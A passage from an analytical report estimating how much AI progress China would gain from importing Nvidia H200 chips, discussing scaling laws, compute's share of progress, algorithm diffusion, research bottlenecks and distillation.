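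IFP also expects Beijing to protect Huawei's sales whatever Washington does. It can require state bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to buy Chinese chips, and let private companies import what the domestic industry can't supply. In that case, American sales wouldn't take away the revenue Huawei needs to expand.

The software argument concerns a longer period. Even if Huawei can sell all of its chips today, experienced customers help it find faults and improve its software. DeepSeek may be more useful for this than a government office. IFP accepts that a complete American ban could push more expert developers towards Huawei, but argues that Beijing has already made DeepSeek work with Huawei's chips and that better software is of little use without enough hardware. That is convincing for 2026, but less so for the end of the decade, when Huawei might have more production capacity.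 Neither side estimates how much faster Huawei would grow without competition from Nvidia.

ITIF also argues that China already has a surplus of compute, with about a quarter of global capacity. That figure presumably includes ordinary data-centre computing, and it is much higher than other estimates. Epoch AI puts China's share of AI compute at 10%, and ChinaTalk puts it at about one-seventh including rented chips. ITIF also writes that Chinese companies have strong demand for H200s, which is hard to reconcile with a surplus of suitable chips. Prices also suggest a shortage. According to CNA, by late October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier.

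Events in 2026 have given each side some support. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion while H200 shipments are stalled. Gaining customers that Nvidia had lost would raise Huawei's revenue, but so would higher prices, and Huawei's production was growing anyway. Showing displacement would require evidence that Huawei would have made or sold fewer chips if the H200s had reached their buyers.

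The length of Beijing's import block is evidence against IFP's and CFR's views of Chinese restrictions. IFP expected the restrictions on Nvidia's chips to be short-lived or to narrow if Beijing cared about not falling further behind. CFR thought the H20 ban was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. By leaving 600,000 much better chips in storage, Beijing seems to value chip independence more than either expected. It may believe that the imports would harm Huawei, and it may also worry that Washington could cut off future supplies.

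But the block doesn't refute the argument about supply. If Beijing admits H200s only for training and reserves inference for Chinese chips, that prevents most competition between them, and almost all the H200s it admits would add to China's supply rather than replace Chinese chips. Beijing is least likely to permit sales large enough to displace Huawei.

Importing 890,000 H200s would still add to China's compute even if it displaced all of the 630,000 H100e that IFP expects China to produce in 2026. The net addition would be 260,000 H100e, worth about half a month. If the imports displaced half of that output, the net addition would be 575,000 H100e, worth 1.1 months. Any reduction in Huawei's later production would be a further loss.

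Legal sales might also displace smuggling. Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand seemed to fall when the US first lifted the H20 restrictions. If H200 sales replaced half of the estimated 480,000 H100e smuggled in 2025, the net addition would be 650,000 H100e and the gain would fall from 1.6 months to about 1.3. Some buyers would still want smuggled Blackwell chips, though, because they are faster than the H200.

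The sales could also reduce the American supply of AI chips. The H200 and Nvidia's B200 use the same type of high-bandwidth memory, with six stacks in each H200 and eight in each B200. When memory limits production, every 100,000 new H200s delay about 75,000 B200s, according to IFP. Because a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200, the United States then loses 1.7 times as much compute as China gains.

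Sales to China would reduce American supply only if the chips were newly made. IFP finds weak public evidence that selling the existing inventory would deprive American customers, who had largely stopped buying new H200s. If 700,000 of the 890,000 chips came from inventory, Nvidia would have to make only 190,000, which would reduce American supply by roughly 320,000 H100e. That is about 2% of the compute in the United States at the end of 2025, or three days of progress in the base case. If Nvidia had to make all 890,000, the United States would lose about 1.5 million H100e, or half a month of progress.

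## How assumed returns to scale change the answer

The estimate that 890,000 H200s would gain China 1.6 months depends on the assumed returns to scale, meaning how much capability rises when a developer multiplies its training compute by a given factor and keeps its methods the same. The chips would provide 45% more compute, which would gain China about two and a half months if compute has driven most of the recent progress, but less than one month if better methods have.

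### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the size of its training run. The best-known one comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models to find the best way to spend a fixed amount of compute. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team then built on its own advice. It predicts the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text:

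L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow, and their sum is the reducible loss.

Training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with more compute can enlarge the model, the dataset or both. With the best division between them, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The original exponents, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, give a combined exponent of 0.155:

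10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70 and 1.45^(−0.155) ≈ 0.94

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and 1.45 times the compute cuts it by 5–6%. Halving the reducible loss takes almost 90 times as much compute.

These exponents were somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They got 0.348 and 0.366, which raises the combined exponent to 0.178 and the two cuts to 34% and 6.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published paper made the fit worse. Their stated margins of error were also far too narrow, and would have required about 600,000 training runs to justify.

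The 2022 paper's practical advice to increase model size and data at about the same rate has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it under various changes to the analysis. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices about training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions.

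The exact exponents assumed for returns to scale have little effect on an estimate in months, because they change the value of extra chips and the speed of frontier progress equally.

### From loss to capability

The law also predicts loss, which few people care about directly. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter. The re-estimated formula gives it a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. With ten times the compute, the loss would be 1.92. That cuts the reducible loss by a third but the total by less than 3%, and neither figure measures what the larger model could newly do. The loss is an average over all words, most of them easy to predict, and it leaves out whatever developers add after pretraining.

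Benchmark scores are closer to capability, but they follow an S-shaped curve. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, to their training compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. That increase takes a model from 50% to 69%, but from 90% to only 95%.

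Indices such as the ECI correct for this by accounting for each benchmark's difficulty. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues (2025), ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units wherever a model starts. By their conversion to METR's time horizons, the model can then complete tasks about four times as long. The same tenfold increase in compute is therefore a 3% improvement when measured by loss and a fourfold improvement when measured by task length. To convert it into months of progress, we need to know how much of the frontier's progress came from compute.

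### The share of progress due to compute

Let s be the share of recent capability growth that is due to physical compute. Suppose the frontier rises by R points a year while compute grows by a factor of g. Compute then contributes s × R points a year, and a k-fold increase adds s × R × ln k / ln g points. Dividing by the frontier's monthly progress, R / 12, gives

months gained = 12 × s × ln k / ln g

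R cancels, so the result doesn't depend on the units of capability. The base case is one version of this formula. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, s is ln 5 / ln 15, or 0.59. Other values of s correspond to other rates of efficiency growth:

| s | Matching efficiency growth | k = 1.45 (H200s under the cap) | k = 3 (one laboratory) | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43× a year | 0.8 months | 2.5 months | 5.2 months |
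| 0.6 | 2.9× | 1.7 | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.2× | 2.5 | 7.4 | 15.5 |

The number of months gained is proportional to s, so uncertainty about s matters about as much as uncertainty about China's chip stock. For the H200s, it shifts the estimate by less than two months in either direction. For a tenfold increase, the estimate ranges from five months to more than a year, depending on s.

The values of s and g must come from the same period. If compute growth slows to 2.5-fold a year while methods keep improving threefold, s falls to 0.45 and a tenfold increase in compute is worth 13.7 months. Changing g but leaving s at 0.6 would wrongly give 18 months.

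### Evidence on the share

Models that share their methods but differ in size provide the most direct evidence. Ho and colleagues found that a fivefold increase in compute adds about 0.27 capability units within the LLaMA families. Better methods added 0.30 units a year at the frontier. If compute grows fivefold a year, s is therefore about 0.48. For individual families, s ranges from 0.33 to 0.55.

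Whitfill and colleagues used their time-horizon data to estimate that efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 37), which gives an s of 0.56 (0.31 to 0.71). The estimate includes post-training and measures something closer to useful work than a text-prediction score, but it depends on the same two model families as their earlier result.

The most prominent claim for a high s comes from Mertens and colleagues, who attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to it. That percentage can't be used directly as s, because it describes how much compute contributes to a leading model's predicted score, while s is a share of growth. They also find that compute explains all of the growth between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but training compute rose about 5,000-fold between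 those two models in a year and a half, much faster than at the actual frontier. GPT-4 was already available when Meta released Llama 2, and the compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside estimate eight times as large as Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Scaling was still the main driver when Mertens and colleagues left out such estimates.

The regression is more useful than the headline result. It shows that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with fivefold annual compute growth, this again gives an s of 0.56. Including the advantage that GPT-4.5 gained from OpenAI's own methods would lower s to just under 0.5.

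Estimates of efficiency growth from other kinds of evidence imply a much wider range:

| Evidence | Yearly efficiency growth | s with fivefold compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core learning algorithms only | 1.3× | 0.86 |
| Patel and Han, public methods and data | 1.57× | 0.78 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods | 3.5× | 0.56 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons | 3.5× (1.9–37×) | 0.56 (0.31–0.71) |
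| Ho and colleagues, capability scores | 6× (4–20×) | 0.48 (0.33–0.55) |
| MIRI, catching up to known levels | 16–44× | 0.30–0.37 |

The 44-fold figure comes from a rerun of the MIRI analysis that excluded the models critics had blamed for the high rate, which makes the fast catch-up rate harder to dismiss. Mertens and colleagues see the same contrast in their data. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold over their sample period, even though compute was the dominant factor at the frontier. Estimates for a country that only wants to reach levels others have already reached should therefore use a lower s than estimates for one that wants to lead.

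Historical studies tend to put the share higher. Ho and colleagues (2024) divided the gains in text prediction using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Compute, meaning larger models and more data, accounted for 60–95% of the gains. Its share was about 59% between an early language model of 2012 and one of 2016, and about 93% between an early Transformer of 2018 and OpenAI's GPT-3. The share was lower in image recognition, where Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributes 30–55% of the improvement to compute and 25–70% to algorithms.

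### Gains that need both

Some progress doesn't clearly belong to either side, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that two such methods account for most of the historical efficiency gains, and this still held when they varied a key assumption about scaling by 25% in either direction. A developer that already has the methods gets the extra savings by making its runs larger, so those savings should count towards s when valuing a shipment.

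The most extreme version of this argument supports a value near 0.9, which Byrnes's estimate for core learning algorithms implies. But that estimate leaves out better data, longer context windows and reasoning, all of which have made models more capable. The value of 0.86 is an upper bound rather than a best guess.

The tests by Sanderson and colleagues suggest the opposite for small developers, who can use compute-independent methods without extra hardware. Nobody has a complete list of which recent improvements are compute-independent, so the experiments can't determine the value of s at the frontier.

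Whitfill and colleagues go further than any of these estimates by assuming that progress in methods depends on compute. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. If compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI projects, AI systems would manage month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend. If progress also depends on the number of researchers, and that number keeps growing, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%.

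These forecasts correspond to an s close to 1, because they count the methods researchers discover by using compute as part of compute's effect. They show how much a compute shortage would slow AI progress if that assumption is right, but they aren't independent evidence for it. Time horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did many other inputs, including the number of researchers.

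### Has the share fallen?

Compute's share of frontier progress may have fallen since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the frontier began advancing faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, its pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If compute kept growing fivefold a year and contributing 0.27 units a year, its share of progress fell from 0.77 to 0.39.

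This calculation probably exaggerates the fall. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and reasoning models need more compute for each answer, so some of the acceleration came from using chips in a new way. Epoch AI's separate trend for non-reasoning models has the same problem. That trend is 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the whole frontier. The gap would suggest that compute explains at most 43% of recent progress only if the extra 8 points came entirely from methods and developers kept giving non-reasoning models their largest training runs.

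A range of 0.4 to 0.7 seems reasonable for the direct effect of compute. It includes the base case and most of the central estimates from direct comparisons, and leaves some room for the recent acceleration and the scale-dependent gains. With this range, the H200s under the export cap would gain China as a whole 1.1 to 1.9 months, and a tenfold increase in compute would gain it 7 to 12.

### Diminishing returns

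All of these calculations assume that every doubling of compute is worth the same amount. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that the well-known scaling graphs give a misleading impression of steady progress. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line can represent a very poor return on each additional unit of compute. According to the summary in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, scaling has been a huge success in practice even though the laws that inspired it show extremely poor returns. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) extends the criticism to reinforcement learning.

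The scaling curves do show diminishing returns, but the writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that they always have, and that the question is whether returns are now worse than the known power laws predict. That is also the right question for an estimate in months, because the estimate already uses the logarithm of compute and compares the gain with progress that the frontier made under the same laws.

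There is some evidence that returns are getting worse than that. When Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers in half by training compute, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.10 in the lower half but only 0.47 in the upper half. With the coefficients for the upper half, s would be about 0.4. The difference may be partly due to measurement error, because developers rarely disclose the compute of their largest models, and errors in the estimates make the measured relationship flatter than the real one. The researchers also found no significant change in the effect of compute over time.

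The flattening that Whitfill and colleagues saw at the top of their model families may have occurred because the larger models had less data for each parameter, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 models of all sizes on the same data. After an adjustment for this, a straight line explained 95% of the remaining variation and a curve with falling returns explained 97%, which is weak evidence for worsening returns.

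If returns to compute worsened while methods kept improving at the same rate, large additions of compute would lose the most value. Suppose each doubling of a country's compute adds a fifth less capability than the one before. The H200s under the cap amount to about half a doubling, so their value would hardly change. A tenfold increase contains more than three doublings and would be worth 8 months instead of 10. A follower might also get better returns than the leader because it starts with less compute. This probably doesn't help China's best laboratories much, since their runs are likely to be in the larger half of the sample.

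Diminishing returns can also make a compute shortage delay progress for longer. When Whitfill and colleagues put the curved relationship into their forecast, OpenAI's projected slowdown delayed week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. In their model, all progress ultimately comes from compute, so a developer that gets less from each doubling has to wait for more doublings. Diminishing returns reduce the number of months gained from extra chips only if something other than compute keeps advancing the frontier.

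### Thresholds

Returns might instead jump, with runs below some size gaining little and runs above it gaining a great deal. The forum post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises this possibility in reply to Ord. A single $100,000 query might be worthwhile despite poor average returns if it could solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. This example concerns running models rather than training them, and the post's author isn't sure whether returns actually behave this way. Harithas's argument that China needs enough chips in one laboratory to match the leading American runs also assumes a kind of threshold.

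Suppose an important capability appears only in training runs of at least 10²⁷ FLOP, whatever the methods, and a laboratory can manage 4 × 10²⁶. Multiplying its compute by 1.45 would allow a run of 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still too small, while a tenfold increase would allow one of 4 × 10²⁷. Only the larger infusion would put the capability within reach when the chips arrive.

If the laboratory's compute was growing fivefold a year anyway, it would have crossed the threshold after 6.8 months without new chips. With 1.45 times the compute throughout, it crosses after 4.1 months, so even the small increase saves 2.8 months. This is more than in the base case, because better methods can't lower a threshold that depends on physical size. The tenfold increase saves 6.8 months for this capability, less than in the base case, because the laboratory was already only 6.8 months from the threshold.

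Thresholds therefore matter most if export controls keep a country's compute from growing. A small shipment could then determine whether a laboratory ever reaches a threshold, though most small shipments would not. If the threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale between the laboratory's current run and one a hundred times as large, multiplying its compute by 1.45 would give it an 8% chance of reaching the threshold, and a tenfold increase would give it a 50% chance. A government that fears a particular capability has reason to care about the chance of reaching it even when the average gain is only a month or two.

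The evidence for sharp thresholds in training is thin. The S-shaped curve on a single benchmark can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, but this effect fades when researchers combine many benchmarks. The model families that Whitfill and colleagues studied improved fairly smoothly over about four orders of magnitude of compute. An average over many tasks could still hide a jump in some narrow skill.

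Scale-dependent methods are the most plausible source of real thresholds, but Sanderson and colleagues expect their benefits to emerge gradually rather than at one universal scale. Their main modern example is mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token and helps mostly in training runs above 10²³ FLOP. It helped DeepSeek train its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed no better. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, DeepSeek's run comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek had therefore already passed the scale at which this method becomes useful, so any threshold that new imports could help it cross would be one that nobody has yet identified.

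## Algorithms developed at home and copied from the leaders

The estimates of returns to scale assume that a developer's methods stay fixed. A developer short of chips also tries to improve its methods, through its own research or by copying the leaders. Both shorten its lag, but extra chips mainly speed up its own research, since most copied methods would arrive without them.

### The lag when methods differ

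If the leader has better methods as well as more chips, its advantage in effective compute is the product of the two:

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio × efficiency ratio) / ln G

Each ratio is the leader's value divided by the follower's. Take a 10-to-1 compute gap in the base case, in which compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold a year. If every new method reaches the follower at once, the efficiency ratio is 1 and the lag is 10.2 months. If methods arrive six months late, the follower uses the leader's algorithms of half a year ago. The efficiency ratio is then 3^0.5, or 1.73, and

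12 × ln(10 × 1.73) / ln 15 ≈ 12.6 months

The six-month delay adds only 2.4 months to the lag, because better methods provide only about 40% of the growth in effective compute.

If the follower copies no methods from the leader, its lag depends on its own research. If it also finds nothing itself, the efficiency of its methods falls behind by another factor of three every year. If it started with methods as good as the leader's, it would trail by 15.1 months after one year and 19.9 after two. Suppose instead that it does research with a tenth of the leader's compute. In the economic model of research used for the base case, efficiency is eventually proportional to research compute raised to the power of 0.68. The leader's methods would then be 4.8 times as efficient as the follower's, and the lag would settle at 17.2 months.

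| Methods that reach the follower | Efficiency ratio | Lag | Gain from doubling the follower's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at once | 1 | 10.2 months | 3.1 months |
| All, six months late | 1.73 | 12.6 | 3.1 |
| None, with own research | 4.8 | 17.2 | 5.2 |
| None, without own research (after one year) | 3 | 15.1, and growing | 5.2 |

The last column shows how much sooner the follower reaches a given capability. A follower that copies everything gets methods that improve threefold a year with or without new chips, so a doubling is worth the usual 3.1 months, whether the methods arrive at once or half a year late. An isolated follower gains more. If it does no research, compute is its only source of progress, so G falls from 15 to 5 and a doubling is worth 5.2 months. If it does research, the doubling eventually also makes its methods 1.6 times as efficient, which happens to give the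 same gain.

Diffusion therefore shortens the lag considerably and makes each extra chip worth less. But even with instant diffusion, a lag of 10.2 months remains. Chips explain all of it, because they are then the only difference between the two developers.

The 890,000 H200s allowed under the export cap would multiply China's compute by 1.45. By the formula, that would be enough to make up for the loss if secrecy delayed the arrival of new methods by about four months.

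All four cases give a lag longer than the seven months that Epoch AI has measured for China. To be only seven months behind with a tenth of the compute, a follower would have to be about twice as efficient as the leader, which copying alone can't achieve.

### Research with fewer chips

Chinese laboratories do a good deal of original work on efficiency. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described some of it in testimony to a US House committee. DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each word to the others, that needs less compute, and Z.ai has adopted it. Moonshot built another such form for texts of up to a million tokens. Alibaba and Moonshot have also moved their models towards 4-bit numbers. Chan attributes much of this work to the shortage of compute.

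*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an analyst who credits Chinese laboratories with reducing the complexity of the attention calculation by an order of magnitude. The overall gain in efficiency is smaller, because attention is only one part of a model's computation and its share is largest for long texts.

Sanderson and colleagues classify sparse attention, in which each word is compared with only some of the others, and mixture of experts as compute-dependent. They estimate that sparse attention cuts the compute needed by a factor of about five to seven and mixture of experts by about seven, but mainly in large models or with very long texts. Some of the methods that Chinese developers rely on most would therefore be most useful in the large runs that export controls make difficult. American developers can copy these methods and use them on a larger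 scale. Other techniques, such as FlashAttention, a faster way of doing the same attention calculation, help at any size.

Finding such methods takes experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of released models took only 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024. They estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest of the spending includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Epoch AI's total of $5 billion for OpenAI assumes that the company spread its research compute costs over two years. Without that assumption, the total would be $4 billion, and the share for final runs would still be only 12%.

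A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's budget could afford a final run as large as OpenAI's if it skipped all the experiments. If copying let followers do this, most of their compute should go to final runs, and for these two companies it clearly doesn't. The higher share that MiniMax spent on final runs suggests that copying may save some compute, but that share falls to about 12% without the final runs of its Hailuo video models. The 12% is somewhat too low because the research budget still includes work on Hailuo. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Followers still choose to spend most of their research compute on something other than final runs, so extra chips could improve their methods as well as enlarge their models.

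### How much compute an innovation needs

The best evidence that extra chips would not improve a restricted country's algorithms much comes from a study by Peter Barnett of MIRI. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimates the total operations used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. The Transformer needed about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's older P100 chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, though some of these required many chips for a short test.

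Limiting each project to the training compute of GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, so Barnett expects export controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will need around 1,000 H100s. That is still a small fraction of a Chinese stock of about 2 million H100e, so he seems right that a Chinese laboratory has enough chips to make a typical discovery.

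The catalogue is weaker evidence about the rate of discovery. It leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that a method still helps in large models. A laboratory with 50,000 chips could run 50 projects of 1,000 chips each at once, and one with 500,000 could run 500. If few ideas work, the second laboratory should find more of those that do. The catalogue also excludes post-training and everything that closed developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept secret, which may have taken far more compute.

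### Can researchers replace chips?

Contrary to Barnett, the AI Futures Project treats experiments as a tight bottleneck. In its model, AI systems that increase research talent a thousandfold speed up progress only 25-fold, because the amount of compute stays the same. It therefore argues that even if China had a two- to fourfold advantage in human talent, it would make very little difference.

That doesn't quite follow, because a large advantage in researchers would matter even under the project's own figures, provided that China had one. If each doubling of talent multiplies speed by the same factor, a 25-fold gain in speed from a thousandfold increase in talent means that twice the talent gives 1.4 times the speed and four times the talent gives 1.9 times. If the bottleneck tightens gradually, the first few doublings are worth even more.

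In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily laboratories can replace research compute with people. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the laboratories bought more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly they responded to the change in relative prices. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers can largely replace each other, and if it is near 0, research needs them in fixed proportions.

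Their first estimate was 2.58, which would let a country with many good researchers make up for much of its shortage of chips. They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run:

experiments ∝ research compute / training compute

The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, after allowing for the larger tests that larger models need. More researchers would therefore achieve nothing without more experiments.

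In the second version, if a laboratory receives ten times as many chips and enlarges its experiments and training runs equally, the ratio above doesn't change. The laboratory can run no more near-frontier experiments than before, so its methods improve no faster. The extra chips are then worth the 10 months of the base case, with no bonus from faster research. Compute is a severe bottleneck in this version, but only relative to the size of the models the laboratory wants to build.

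The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI. If that ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with several other economists, calls the results inconclusive and proposes that laboratories give teams randomly assigned amounts of staff and compute to find out.

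The same paper suggests a cruder method, which assumes that a laboratory spends its money sensibly, so that each input's share of research spending equals its weight in producing results. It also estimates that in the long run, 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, based on the rough observation that both have grown about threefold a year. Together, these assumptions mean that multiplying a developer's compute by k eventually multiplies its effective compute by k^(1 + w), where w is the weight of experimental compute.

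Estimates of w differ a lot. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, which would make w about 0.86, but the compute spending presumably includes the cost of serving users. An older estimate that salaries make up a third of the cost of developing a model suggests 0.67. The values that Whitfill and colleagues cited for OpenAI imply about 0.33. The H200s under the cap would be worth between 2.2 and 3.1 months to a country that developed all its own methods, compared with 1.6 months if it copied everything.

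China is somewhere between these extremes. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five itself, which he thinks overstates its share because developers tend to cite their own work. If 5/17 of a Chinese developer's efficiency growth comes from its own research and responds to compute as in the base case's economic model, a doubling of compute would be worth 3.7 months instead of 3.1, and the H200s 2.0 months instead of 1.6. The number of innovations is a poor measure of their importance, and chips also help a developer get copied methods to work. Still, the adjustment for home research is probably closer to a few weeks than to the full extra month or more.

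### How methods spread

The other 12 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from papers published outside the company. Developers that release a model's weights (its trained parameters) also reveal its design, and Chinese developers often publish detailed technical reports as well. According to the AI Futures Project, competitors learn about even closed models by talking to them, reading their documentation and hiring the people who built them. The project thinks this is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another.

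Sometimes knowing that an advance is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Knowing only the outlines of its design, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half as much training compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

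The base case assumes that methods spread instantly, which is slightly too favourable to the follower. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. Including that delay in the base case adds 1.2 months to the lag. A seven-month delay, as with AlphaFold 2, would add 2.8 months. With these delays and a 10-to-1 compute gap, the lag would be 11 to 13 months.

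Epoch AI uses these cases in a broader argument about whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can keep up. An efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and Epoch AI doubts that either innovation or copying does so. Companies with more compute can run more experiments, and they pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, though some of these discoveries may not have needed much compute.

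Leading companies also copy from followers. They read the academic literature and can study open Chinese models in detail, and researchers move in both directions between richer and poorer laboratories. This is a strong reason to doubt that copying could put a follower ahead. But copying still matters, because a follower that lost access to the leaders' methods would fall much further behind, as the isolated cases in the table show. The leaders would lose less without copying, since they find more of their methods themselves.

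A copied method may also help a follower less than it helps the leader. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods, such as the Transformer, save more compute in larger runs. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore gets only part of the benefit from these methods.

Mertens and colleagues found that some developers get much more performance than others from the same amount of compute, which could mean that methods don't spread completely. After allowing for release dates, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. But models from a single company also varied, with a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A company presumably knows its own methods, so secrets can't explain that variation. The differences between companies may likewise reflect their training data, their use of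 stronger models as teachers, or a focus on small models, as well as algorithms that others lack.

### Leaders first, followers later

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why even perfect diffusion of algorithms doesn't close the gap. They consider better algorithms and cheaper hardware together and distinguish two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect improves the model that a given budget buys. A new method therefore helps the follower match the leader's earlier models, but it also helps the leader build better ones.

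In the simplest version of the model, everyone gets each improvement immediately and nobody's spending changes. The largest investors then reach every new capability first, and others follow in order of their budgets. If compute stayed constant and efficiency tripled every year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach each capability 25 months after the leader. The lag in the base case is much shorter because both developers also add chips.

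Tasks with a performance ceiling are an exception. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute no longer gives the leader a useful advantage and followers can catch up. For a government worried about one specific capability, the date a follower reaches it matters more than how far ahead the leader is at that time.

Pilz and colleagues also drop the assumption that everyone gets improvements at the same time. Large companies attract many of the best researchers, often find new methods first and have become reluctant to publish them. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observed that by then improvements spread mainly through employees who changed companies.

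This secrecy seems to have continued. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* noted in September 2026 that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remained largely unpublished. Chinese developers are generally more open, although Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024. As long as Chinese laboratories publish more than American ones, papers and open weights carry more knowledge from China to the United States than the other way.

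Nobody seems to have measured whether diffusion has slowed as a result. If the delay had grown from three months to a year, a follower with a tenth of the compute would now trail by 15.1 months instead of 11.4. Measurements of the Chinese lag show no clear jump of that size, but training on the leaders' outputs could have hidden one.

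## Training on the outputs of leading models

A developer that doesn't know how a leader built its model can still train on what the model produces. This is distillation. Google researchers introduced the technique in 2015, and in its original, strict sense a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. Ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next. In the experiments of Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, the quantities that training tries to minimise are:

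ordinary training: loss = −ln q(actual next token)

distillation: loss = −Σ p(a) × ln q(a)

Here q is the student's probability for token a, p is the teacher's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. After the words "the soup was too", a teacher might give 50% to "hot", 30% to "salty" and 5% to "cold". The student can learn from the probabilities of all these endings, whereas a web page would contain only one of them.

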